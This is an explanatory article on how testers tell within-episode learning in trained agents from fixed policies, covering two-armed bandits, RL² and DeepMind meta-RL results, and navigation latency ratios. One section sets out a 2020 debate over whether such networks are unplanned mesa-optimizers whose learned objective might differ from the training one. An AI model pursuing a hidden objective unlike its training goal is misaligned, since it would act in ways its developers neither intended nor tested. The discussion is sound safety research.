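# Behavioural tests for within-episode adaptation in trained agents

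## What it means for a trained agent to learn within an episode

A trained program adapts within an episode when it improves after training has ended because of what it finds out about its surroundings. In behavioural tests for this adaptation, a tester observes only what the program does. The tester gives the program unfamiliar tasks, plots its score over time, changes its surroundings or erases its memory, and checks whether the results fit a program that learns or one that follows a fixed rule.

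Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that works by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers stored in its neural network, so that it collects more reward. The weights determine the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes and anything it remembers.

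Developers often freeze an agent's weights after training. The agent can still learn, but only through its memory of earlier events. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents that solve new tasks with no change to their weights, because the network takes in a record of earlier events along with the current observation. In a recurrent network, this record is a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the new input and the previous list. In a language model, the record is held in the context window, the text that the model processes before each output, which can include its earlier moves and their results. Developers can also keep updating the weights after release, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies how memory and weight updates contribute.

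An episode is the span over which the agent keeps its memory. It may contain several trials, which are separate attempts at the same task. Between trials the environment goes back to its starting position, but the memory stays. Between episodes the memory goes too, and the agent meets a new task. (Some papers swap the words. For Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, a trial is a series of episodes.)

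Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, review how psychology, biology and computer science define learning, and warn that a definition based only on connection weights risks being too narrow. They propose that a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change in a way that alters its possible behaviour and its reactions to that information. An agent with frozen weights and a changing memory seems to meet this definition. They also point out that a system can store something and never show it, which is a weakness of purely behavioural definitions and also of behavioural tests.

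### A machine with two arms

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained some of the first meta-reinforcement learning networks on a task small enough to work through by hand. Meta-reinforcement learning is training over many related tasks so that the agent can itself learn a new one quickly. The task uses a machine with two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1; otherwise they give nothing. A coin toss before each episode decides which arm is better, and nothing on the machine shows which it is. Each pull is one trial, and in this example an episode lasts 100 pulls.

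An agent that always pulls the left arm earns 0.9 per pull in half of the episodes and 0.1 in the other half, so it averages 0.5. An agent that picks at random also averages 0.5. Both have a fixed policy, meaning that nothing that happens in the episode changes how they behave.

Now take an agent that repeats its last choice after a reward and switches after a miss. This is win-stay, lose-shift, which Robbins proposed as an early algorithm for such problems, according to *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024). Its first pull is a guess and earns 0.5. After that, every pull leaves a hint. A reward points to the arm just pulled, a miss points to the other arm, and either way the hint is correct with probability 0.9. Win-stay, lose-shift obeys the latest hint, so from the second pull on it is on the good arm nine times in ten and earns

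0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

It never does better than that, because it throws away all the older hints.

A Bayesian learner starts with even odds on the two arms and revises them after each hint using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each hint multiplies the odds in favour of the arm it points to by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Hints for opposite arms cancel, so the learner pulls whichever arm has more hints in its favour and chooses at random if the counts are equal. After three hints, the majority is correct with probability 0.972, and the next pull earns 0.88 on average.

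| Pull | Fixed policy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The fixed policy averages 50 rewards per episode, the win-stay, lose-shift rule about 82, and the Bayesian learner about 89. The last two both adapt by the definition used here, because their gain comes from what they found out earlier in the episode, though win-stay, lose-shift does so more crudely.

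An agent needs memory to learn within an episode, but having memory doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained recurrent networks on a different two-armed task. Under some training conditions, the networks settled on one arm and never tried the other.

### Hidden information, and what an agent does about it

Memory helps with the two-armed machine because the agent can't see everything that matters about its situation. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) note in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that any task in which the agent can see all of this has an optimal policy without memory. POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation. In these tasks, the best action can depend on history. The machine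 looks the same at pull 50 as at pull 1, but the best choice at pull 50 depends on the results of the previous 49 pulls.

Even when an agent's observations contain all the information it needs, limited training can leave it unable to interpret them reliably, so it needs to learn from its mistakes within the episode. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which an agent had to name the garment in a photograph. Each wrong guess lost the agent one point, and the same photograph stayed up for another try. On the training photographs, the best policy is to give the right label at once, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to do so. On new photographs, this agent was sometimes wrong, and it then repeated the same wrong label at every later step. Another version, which tried its next most likely label after each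 wrong guess, performed equally well in training but better on new photographs.

An agent can respond sensibly to hidden information without learning in the sense meant here. Three kinds of behaviour can look alike from outside, but small changes to the machine distinguish them.

Suppose a lamp lights up over the good arm before every pull. An agent that pulls the arm under the lamp earns 0.9 from the start of every episode, whichever arm is good. It reacts to the current observation with a fixed policy and needs no memory.

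Suppose instead that the lamp lights up only before the first pull, and that the good arm then changes sides after every pull. An agent can still earn 0.9 throughout if it remembers which side comes next. It is tracking the current state, which changes during the episode by a rule the agent learned in training. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the classic case of a robot that must track its position in a building where many corridors look the same. In the paper's smallest example, the robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a step blocked by the end of the row leaves the robot where it is. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three identical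 squares. After it steps east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities that it is on the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another step east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

With the original machine, which has fixed arms and no lamp, the agent has to infer a hidden property that lasts for the rest of the episode. It could not have learned this property in training, because the coin toss came afterwards.

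Mathematically, tracking and inference are the same calculation. If b(s) is the probability that the agent assigns to a hidden state s, then after an action and an observation

new b(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, action) × b(s).

The sum accounts for movement between states. When the hidden state can't change, the sum reduces to the old b(s′), leaving only the multiplication by 9 from the two arms. The same update therefore covers both inferring a fixed state and tracking a changing one, and the task determines which of these the agent is doing. Ni and colleagues also distinguish the tasks this way, since the hidden part of the state stays constant through an episode in meta-reinforcement learning but often changes in ordinary partially observable tasks. The distinction matters to a tester because inference improves the score over the episode, while an agent that tracks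 the state by a known rule can achieve a full score from the first step.

### Four tests

Testers have four main ways to tell a learner from a fixed policy. Any of them can mislead when used alone, and the two-armed bandit is simple enough to show where.

A held-out task is one that the developers kept out of training. An agent trained only on episodes in which the left arm was good can earn 0.9 on such episodes by always pulling left, which beats both learners. In an episode in which the right arm is good, it earns 0.1, while the learners score as they did before. A fixed policy should therefore fail on held-out tasks wherever the correct action differs from the one it absorbed in training, while a learner should start near chance and recover. Success on held-out tasks isn't enough to show learning, though, because the agent with the lamp passes every time and learns nothing. The choice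 of task also matters. On a machine that pays 0.6 and 0.4, win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.52, and a tester would need a great many pulls to tell it from a fixed policy at 0.50. The Bayesian learner still climbs towards 0.6. But if the left arm pays 0.4 and the right arm 0.1, a Bayesian learner whose model allows only for the original machine treats every miss on the left as evidence for the right. It keeps switching arms, spends one pull in five on the worse arm and earns 0.34 instead of 0.4. Moeini and colleagues report a similar suspicion that early recurrent agents recognise which training task a new one resembles and act as if it were that task. Recognition still counts as within-episode adaptation, but it stops helping when the new task resembles nothing in training.

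The return curve plots reward against trial number or time within the episode. A fixed policy should give a flat line and a learner a rising one, as in the table above. Testers need to average over many episodes, because an agent that always pulls left does well whenever left happens to be good. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when curves rise on new tasks with frozen weights, the only plausible explanation seems to be that the network runs some reinforcement learning process as it handles its context. That conclusion is premature unless the tester has ruled out simpler causes. If both arms pay more as the machine warms up, even a fixed policy has a rising curve. The tester could detect this by running a known fixed policy on the same machine or by withholding the results from the agent. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward signal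 from their network's input, it performed at chance. A coarse curve can also hide learning. Averaged in blocks of ten pulls, the Bayesian learner goes from 0.84 in the first block to 0.90 in the second, which misses most of its learning because that happens within the first block.

A perturbation is a change that the tester makes to the environment, or to the agent's body, during the episode. The tester expects a learner's score to drop and then recover, and the score of a fixed policy that depended on the old conditions to stay low. If the tester swaps the arms after pull 20, the average reward of an agent that always pulls left goes from 0.9 to 0.1, or from 0.1 to 0.9, and stays there. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.18 on pull 21 and is back at 0.82 on pull 22. The Bayesian learner does far worse because its model treats the arms as stable. By pull 20 it has on average 18 hints for the old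 arm and 2 for the other, a lead of 16. Each later pull reduces the lead by 0.8 on average, so it needs roughly twenty pulls to switch arms, and for most of that time it earns 0.1 per pull. Over those twenty pulls win-stay, lose-shift collects about 16 rewards and the Bayesian learner about 3, so the Bayesian learner comes last in this test even though it is the better learner.

The test measures how well the learner's assumptions fit the change the tester makes. A Bayesian learner whose model gives the arms a 1 in 100 chance of swapping before each pull gives old evidence less weight, and it changes arms after any two pieces of contrary evidence in a row. The same problem arises in animal psychology. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* describes mice in a task where the better lever changes, and compares their choices with a range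 of models, from win-stay, lose-shift to inference about a hidden state. Fast recovery alone doesn't show which of these an animal is using, or even that it is learning, because the agent that follows a lamp lit before every pull also recovers without a single bad pull.

Memory ablation means wiping, shortening, replacing or removing the agent's memory. If the tester wipes the memory after pull 20 and leaves the arms alone, both learners return to 0.5 on pull 21 and then repeat their curves from the beginning. A fixed policy that doesn't use memory performs as before. OpenAI tried such a wipe on a network that controlled a robot hand. Shortening the memory can also show what kind of learner the agent is. If the agent keeps only the last pull, win-stay, lose-shift stays at 0.82, since it never used more, and the Bayesian learner drops to the same 0.82. A drop after a wipe doesn't by itself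 show that the agent was learning. The agent that tracks an arm changing sides also falls to 0.5 when it loses its place, although it hasn't learned anything about the machine. It then stays at 0.5 because it can't work out the side from rewards, while a learner climbs again over the next few pulls. A wipe can also lower performance because the resulting inputs are unfamiliar. The network of Wang and colleagues received the trial number as an input, and it would never have met an empty memory at trial 21 in training.

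## The recurrent networks of 2016 to 2018 and the dispute over unplanned learning

In November 2016, two groups described nearly the same method. Duan and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, named theirs RL² because it uses reinforcement learning to produce a reinforcement learner. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning. Both groups trained a recurrent network on many related tasks, froze its weights and found that it still improved during each new task. Four years later, these results led to a dispute over whether a network can develop this ability without anyone intending it.

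### The set-up

At each step, the networks received their previous action and the resulting reward, along with any observation of the task. Duan and colleagues added a signal that marked the end of each trial.

In each training cycle, a program draws a task at random from a family, such as two-armed slot machines with different payout probabilities. The network plays for one episode, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the results to adjust the network's weights. The program then draws another task. Wang and colleagues trained their simplest network for 20,000 episodes.

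The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward for the whole episode. A poor first trial can therefore be useful if it provides information that leads to better trials later.

*Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) turned the 2016 work into a theory of how the prefrontal cortex learns. It also explained the reasoning behind the frozen-weights test. The algorithm that tuned the weights can't cause an improvement while they stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the network's changing activity. This doesn't show that the network is using what it has found out, so it matters that the DeepMind group also tried withholding the reward.

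The test predates these papers. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the values of an unknown function, giving them the correct value for each input one step late. Those networks also kept improving with their weights fixed. Wang and colleagues presented their method as an extension of this work to tasks in which the network receives only the reward for its action, not the correct action.

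### Bandits

Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payout probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As in the earlier two-armed example, a fixed policy averages 0.5 per pull, so a higher average has to come from learning within the episode.

The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 machines. Thompson sampling, a hand-designed method for these problems, draws a random guess about each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. The Gittins index scores each arm by its long-run prospects and is optimal for a Bayesian agent that values early rewards above late ones, though Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. The last column shows the average for an agent that knows the best arm from the start, which is k/(k + 1) per pull for k arms.

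| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² | Best arm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

RL² performs about as well as the Gittins index until episodes are long and there are many arms. To find out why it then does worse, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and this network performed as well as the index itself. The network could therefore implement a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had produced.

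Wang and colleagues tested their network on bandit problems with two arms and 100 pulls. It beat Thompson sampling but not the Gittins index. The published curve averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so it indicates how well such networks can do but is little evidence of how well a typical one does.

Their tests on unfamiliar kinds of machine are more informative. In one family of machines, the two payout probabilities were linked so that they always added up to 1, as in the earlier example. Networks trained on this family used the link and performed about as well as the Gittins index. Networks did worse when they were trained on linked arms and tested on unrelated ones, or the reverse. Each network had picked up assumptions along with its way of learning. These assumptions allowed for some variation, since a network trained on payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 still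 did well when they were 0.4 and 0.6.

Another task, with eleven arms and five pulls per episode, tested whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm gave 5. An agent that tries the ordinary arms in turn until it finds the best one earns 11 per episode on average. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm averages only 0.55 on that pull, against 1.4 for an ordinary arm, but it then collects 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network started with the eleventh arm. That choice was a habit, since the arm was in the same place in every episode, so the evidence of adaptation is the second pull, which depended on the reward from the first.

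### The same maze twice

Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on a task that required more visual processing and memory. The agent had to find a red block in a maze, which it saw from a first-person view. It earned 1 for reaching the block, lost 0.04 for every step, and lost a little more each time it hit a wall. Each training episode consisted of two trials with the same maze and block position, so an agent that remembered the route could go straight to the block in the second trial. The agent was trained on 1,000 small mazes and tested on 1,000 new ones. The researchers also tested it on larger mazes and in episodes of five trials, neither of which it had encountered in training.

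| Trial | Steps to the target, small mazes | Steps to the target, large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The agent's second path was a quarter shorter than its first in the small mazes and 16 percent shorter in the large ones. After that, it kept most of this gain in the small mazes but much less of it in the large ones. The averages leave out trials in which the agent never reached the target, which made up under 1 percent of trials in the small mazes and 3 to 4 percent in the large ones.

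Duan and colleagues also report that the second path was no longer than the first in 91.7 percent of the small mazes and 71.4 percent of the large ones. This is weaker evidence than the drop in average length, because it counts ties as successes. An agent that forgot everything between trials and always made the same choice in the same place would walk the same path twice, so it would score 100 percent on this measure but show no drop in average length.

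After finding the target, the agent usually went back to it, but occasionally it seemed to have lost the location and explored the maze again. The figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) summarises both 2016 papers similarly, saying that the networks came close to the best known algorithms on simple tasks and that complex tasks remained for future research.

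### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a series of small puzzles. In each one, a monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, one covering food and the other an empty well, and could lift one of them. The food stayed under the same object for six trials, while Harlow shuffled the objects between left and right. Then he brought out two new objects. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After long practice they had learned how this kind of puzzle works and needed only one trial. Their first choice was still a guess, but whether or not they found food, they chose correctly from then on.

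The DeepMind group turned the puzzle into a task on a simulated screen. The network had to look at a cross in the centre, and then at one of two photographs that appeared to the left and right. Choosing one photograph gave a reward of 1, and choosing the other gave a reward of -1. The same pair appeared in every trial of the episode, with the sides shuffled. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 1,000 photographs kept out of training. The network guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on, like the practised monkeys.

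A fixed policy can't reliably choose the right photograph, because nothing in a new photograph shows whether it will be rewarded. The test therefore combines held-out tasks with a return curve, which starts at chance and then jumps, as the puzzle requires. In the 2018 version, Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks, but the published curve averages only the 14 that reached top performance, so the result depends on which networks are counted. Some of the difficulty was unrelated to the puzzle, because the networks also had to learn to keep their view on the screen.

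To check for simpler strategies, they trained the same model on a version in which the losing photograph was new on every trial, and it did equally well. This rules out a network that can only remember the losing photograph and avoid it. But a network could solve the new version without using the reward, by choosing whichever photograph it had seen before. This strategy fails in the original version, where both photographs are familiar after the first trial, so the network needs the reward there.

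### A bandit that keeps changing

Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which a learner keeps an estimate of each option's value and corrects it after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The number α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.8 and the next pull pays nothing, a learner with α = 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.72, and one with α = 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. A high rate works better for a machine whose payouts change often, and a low rate works better for a stable one, where a single miss is probably bad luck.

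In 2007, Behrens and colleagues found that people have a higher learning rate when payouts change often. In 2018, Wang and colleagues gave their network the same kind of task. In half of the episodes, the payouts stayed fixed for 100 trials and then swapped every 25 trials. In the other half, the changeable period came first. With its weights frozen, the network also behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in the changeable periods. The researchers estimated the rate from the network's choices alone, by fitting the Rescorla-Wagner rule to ten trials at a time. The pattern held in eight separate training runs.

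This is a mild perturbation test, because the network had been trained on both stable and changeable periods. It shows that the network adapts and also adjusts how fast it adapts. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the fitted rates with the 0.00005 used in training means little, although they stress that the fitted rates are orders of magnitude larger. The training rate sets the size of a change to the weights, while a fitted rate sets the size of a change to an estimate. A good fit also does not show that the network contains a number like α. The researchers fitted the same rule to an agent that used Bayes' rule and had no such number, and its fitted rate also rose and fell. They also looked inside the network and found that the activity of 37 percent of its units tracked how changeable the payouts were.

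### The dispute

In 2020 Adam Scholl, who by his own account did not work in machine learning, wrote up an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of both of Wang's papers. According to Scholl's notes, Botvinick's group was training recurrent networks on series of related tasks when it noticed that a network had become a second learning algorithm, which nobody had tried to design. Networks with another type of memory gave the same result, and the group came to think that this happens whenever a system has a memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training tasks are related. Wang and colleagues make much the same claim in the 2018 paper, where they call the learning an emergent effect of these conditions.

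Scholl found this alarming because of an idea from AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had considered what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, which they called mesa-optimization. An optimizer, in their sense, searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They worried that mesa-optimization might arise without the programmers intending it, and that the network's objective might differ from the one used in training. Scholl thought the DeepMind networks were a fairly clear example, and tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce such systems.

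Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied that the result followed from basic theory. The best policy in a partially observable task depends on history, so a well-trained agent will explore first and then settle on the better arm. Shah found this no stranger than a network that plays the video game Pong by responding to the ball's position. He accepted that one could call the behaviour a learned learning algorithm, but objected that readers were changing their minds over something they should have expected.

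An agent playing Pong can see the ball, but an agent choosing between arms can't see which one is better. The Pong comparison ignores this difference, which matters to a tester. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. A network must adapt to do well on these machines, so once training has succeeded, the adaptation is unsurprising.

But theory describes the best policy without guaranteeing that training will find it. RL² fell short of that policy in its mazes and on the 50-armed machines, as did 36 of the 50 networks in the 2018 photograph task. Under some conditions training can even favour not adapting, as it did with Lange and Sprekeler's networks, which stuck to one arm.

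Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Shah that none of this was new and gave his own explanation for it. A training algorithm can use the result of an action only after the agent has taken it, so if good actions require learning during the episode, the network has to do that learning itself. His main objection to Scholl was that the experiments showed how the networks behaved but gave no evidence about their internal structure, so they had little bearing on mesa-optimization. This follows from the 2019 paper's definition, under which whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs. The paper's example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for anything.

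Scholl replied that Botvinick's co-authors had published widely in machine learning, so he doubted that ignorance of the basics explained their surprise. Shah conceded that this counted against his view that the result was obvious, but noted that the 2018 paper addressed neuroscientists, who might well find it new. Scholl also found it hard to imagine an agent that navigates mazes quickly and reliably without something one could reasonably call search. Shah replied that if "search" covers that much, any generally intelligent system trained in this way is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make mesa-optimization more or less likely.

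Scholl's most specific answer was that the researchers themselves drew conclusions about structure from behaviour. He quoted a passage and an experiment that he took to be OpenAI's, though both come from the 2016 preprint by Wang and colleagues. Each trial in that experiment begins with a choice between two actions. One usually leads to place A and the other to place B, but each has a 1 in 4 chance of leading to the other place. In each episode, one place gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to A, ends up at B by chance, and receives a reward. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions will repeat the action, while one that uses a model of the task will switch, because the other action is more likely to lead back to B. The network switched, which Wang and colleagues described as the pattern that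 neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning with an internal model, though they added that other interpretations were possible.

The network could remember which place is currently giving reward and take the action that usually leads there. The links between actions and places were the same in every episode, so training could have made this a habit. Such a network would make the same choices without comparing two plans, which supports Hubinger's objection. Behaviour can still rule out particular mechanisms. A network that only strengthened rewarded actions would have failed this test, and a win-stay, lose-shift rule is too crude to match the better bandit scores.

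Abram Demski, another researcher on AI alignment, thought that requiring search might miss part of the risk. He distinguished an inner searcher, which compares options and picks the best-scoring one, from an inner controller, which steers towards a result by simple rules, as a thermostat does. He agreed that nothing in the experiments pointed to search. But an inner reinforcement learner could still pose a risk without planning, because it could adapt to new situations and behave in ways its developers had never seen. Demski at first took the DeepMind results as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, but later said they were only a small amount of evidence.

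Demski also asked whether the networks had acquired a general way of learning or just a very good model of their training tasks. A system trained on weather in which rain comes in streaks will, with its weights frozen, predict rain more confidently after several wet days than after one. During a wet week its forecasts will seem to improve with practice, yet it may only be applying a pattern it learned in training. Demski did not know which description fitted the DeepMind networks, and suspected that there was no sharp line between the two. Both count as within-episode adaptation, and distinguishing them would require tasks unlike those in training.

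### Three senses of "unplanned"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "unplanned" and its relatives, which can mean at least three things.

Adaptation may be unplanned in the sense that the developers did not design for it. The adaptation in RL² was planned, since Duan and colleagues set out to make a network that learns and chose its inputs, memory and training objective for that purpose. The adaptation in DeepMind's published work was also planned, since the key concept Wang and colleagues describe is training a network to carry out its own learning procedure. Botvinick's story may still be accurate, but only if it concerns an earlier stage, before the group knew what it had found and began to design experiments around it.

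The learning may also be unplanned in the sense that the developers did not predict it. Predicting an effect is different from intending it, since people can foresee effects they do not want and can be surprised by the form an intended effect takes. By the time of the preprint, Wang and colleagues expected their network to solve Harlow's puzzle as the monkeys had, but they called it surprising that a training method without a model of the task led to behaviour that looked like the use of one.

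Finally, adaptation may be unplanned because nobody could have predicted it from theory. Shah's argument applies here and is convincing for these experiments. Duan and colleagues themselves trace the idea of treating an unknown task as a task with a hidden part to Feldbaum's 1960 work on control theory. But the argument doesn't contradict Botvinick, whose claim was about what his group had intended and noticed, not what theory could have predicted.

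Scholl's safety concern depends more on what developers intend and expect than on what a theorist could have told them, because developers test for the abilities they have in mind. Below, "unplanned adaptation" is used in the first sense, to mean adaptation that the developers did not set out to produce. The evidence for whether a case fits this definition is what the developers wrote about their aims before they ran the test, since no return curve can show it.

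## Navigation agents: time to the goal, unseen maps and transplanted memory

An agent that remembers where it has been should reach the same place sooner the second time, so navigation offers a simple way to measure learning within an episode. RL² reached the goal modestly sooner on its second run through a new maze. Other researchers expressed the comparison between first and second visits as a ratio, and found that a gain in a familiar maze can disappear when an agent has to handle many mazes.

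### The latency ratio

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in the same month as the RL² paper, described DeepMind agents that searched 3D mazes for a goal using a first-person view. Each time an agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and was moved to a random spot in the same maze. It then had to find the goal again, as many times as it could before time ran out. The agent kept its memory between searches, so each search is a trial in the terms used here.

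The walls of the five mazes never moved, so a network could learn a maze's layout during training. In two of the mazes, the goal also stayed in one place throughout training and testing. In the other three, it moved at the start of each episode and stayed there until the end, so the network had to find its new position every episode.

The latency ratio compares the first search with the later ones:

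latency ratio = time to reach the goal first ÷ average time to reach it again in the same episode.

An agent that learns nothing useful should have a ratio of about 1. The table gives both times in seconds for three kinds of agent: one with no memory, one with a simple recurrent network, and the full agent, which has a larger recurrent network and also receives its own speed, last action and last reward. Mirowski and colleagues trained the full agent to predict depth as a side task, which sped up its learning.

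| Maze | Goal | No memory | Simple recurrent | Full agent | Ratio, full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Fixed | 8.8, then 8.7 | 6.1, then 5.9 | 5.9, then 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Large | Fixed | 24.2, then 22.9 | 15.5, then 14.9 | 10.9, then 11.0 | 1.0 |
| I-shaped | Moves | 9.3, then 9.0 | 15.3, then 3.2 | 8.8, then 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Small | Moves | 11.0, then 9.9 | 11.1, then 9.2 | 14.0, then 7.1 | 2.0 |
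| Large | Moves | 27.3, then 28.2 | 21.5, then 29.7 | 15.4, then 15.0 | 1.0 |

Mirowski and colleagues took the gains in the I-shaped maze and the small maze as evidence that the agent explores until it finds the goal and then returns to it directly. In the large maze with a moving goal, no agent returned to the goal much faster than it had first reached it, presumably because of the maze's size. In the fixed-goal mazes, the ratios were near 1 because the agents already knew from training where the goal was.

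The agent without memory serves as a control. Its times barely changed in the I-shaped maze, so the later searches weren't inherently easier. But in the small maze with a moving goal, it had a ratio of 1.1 despite having no memory. The time limit may explain this, because a slow search that starts late in the episode is less likely to finish, and only finished searches count. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of learning.

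The ratio can also mislead in comparisons between agents. In the I-shaped maze, the simple recurrent agent has a ratio of 4.8, higher than the full agent's 3.5, but it was slower on both the first search and the later ones. Its ratio is high because its first search took so long. The times come from the best agent of each kind, out of 64 training runs with different settings.

Total reward would have been a worse measure of memory than the ratio. In the large maze with a moving goal, the five best full agents averaged 59 percent of a professional player's score, yet the best of them showed almost no sign of remembering where the goal was.

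### The same measure on many maps

Mirowski and colleagues expected their agents to struggle in mazes newly generated by a program because the agents' memory capacity was limited. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) tested a simplified version of the DeepMind agent in such mazes. They generated 1,100 mazes, used up to 1,000 for training and kept 100 for testing.

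They calculated the ratio separately for each episode. If the agent reaches the goal N times, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, then

latency ratio = (N − 1) × τ₁ ÷ (τ_N − τ₁).

An agent that reaches the goal at steps 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 has a ratio of 3 × 400 ÷ 600, or 2.

Averaging such ratios over episodes pushes the result upwards. Suppose an agent without memory takes 100 steps and then 300 in one episode, and 300 and then 100 in the next. Its first and later searches both average 200 steps, but its two ratios are 1/3 and 3, which average 1.67. Dividing one average time by the other, as was done for the DeepMind figures, avoids this problem. Dhiman and colleagues seem to have averaged the ratios, which makes their positive results a little less convincing and their negative results more convincing.

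The ratio stayed above 1, a positive result, when an agent was trained and tested in a single maze with a moving goal. This experiment was repeated in ten mazes, whereas DeepMind had used only three with moving goals. The agents remembered something about the goal, but their later routes were longer than the shortest path.

Agents trained on many mazes did not show this gain. With 1,000 training mazes, the ratio was close to 1 on the 100 unseen mazes, and the agent made no measurable use of what it had seen earlier in the episode. The ratio was also close to 1 on ten of the training mazes, so the agent seems never to have acquired the ability, although Dhiman and colleagues describe the result as a failure to transfer it to new maps. The agents that did return faster had each trained in only one maze and could have stored its layout in their weights.

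Reward on the unseen mazes improved as the number of training mazes rose from 10 to 100, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the agent learned a way of exploring that works reasonably well in an average maze. That would be a fixed policy, despite the higher reward on unseen mazes.

The agent was also tested on two very simple maps, each with two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route 50.4 percent of the time on one map and 42.6 percent on the other, about what choosing at random would give. The second figure has an error range of 35 points either way, so it is weak evidence by itself.

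These results cover one network design and one training method. RL² agents had already taken shorter second paths in unseen mazes, although Dhiman and colleagues believed they were the first to measure the reuse of map information by such agents on unseen maps. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) used a similar comparison in arenas whose rooms and corridors changed every episode, and counted faster returns as evidence that the agent had memorised the goal's location.

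More recent agents have done better in unfamiliar places. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) tested a recurrent agent in 10,000 new mazes. The agent could see only the nine squares around it, but it reached the goal in 96 percent of cases. Its early routes were often roundabout, but by its last attempt they were close to the shortest path.

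In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) placed an agent in simulated houses it had never seen and asked it to find up to 80 small objects, one after another. With its weights frozen, it found them more often and by shorter routes as the episode went on. The objects lay in random places, so the agent couldn't rely on knowing where people usually keep such things. The target also changed between searches, so repeating one successful route wouldn't have been enough.

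### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Faster returns show that an agent remembers something useful, but not how much of its surroundings it has stored. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) examined this with agents that could not see. The agents had to reach a point at given coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start, in a simulated copy of a real building.

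At each step, the agent received these coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and its distance to the goal, capped at half a metre. It had no camera or touch sensor, so it could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position hadn't changed as expected. It could move 25 centimetres forward, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

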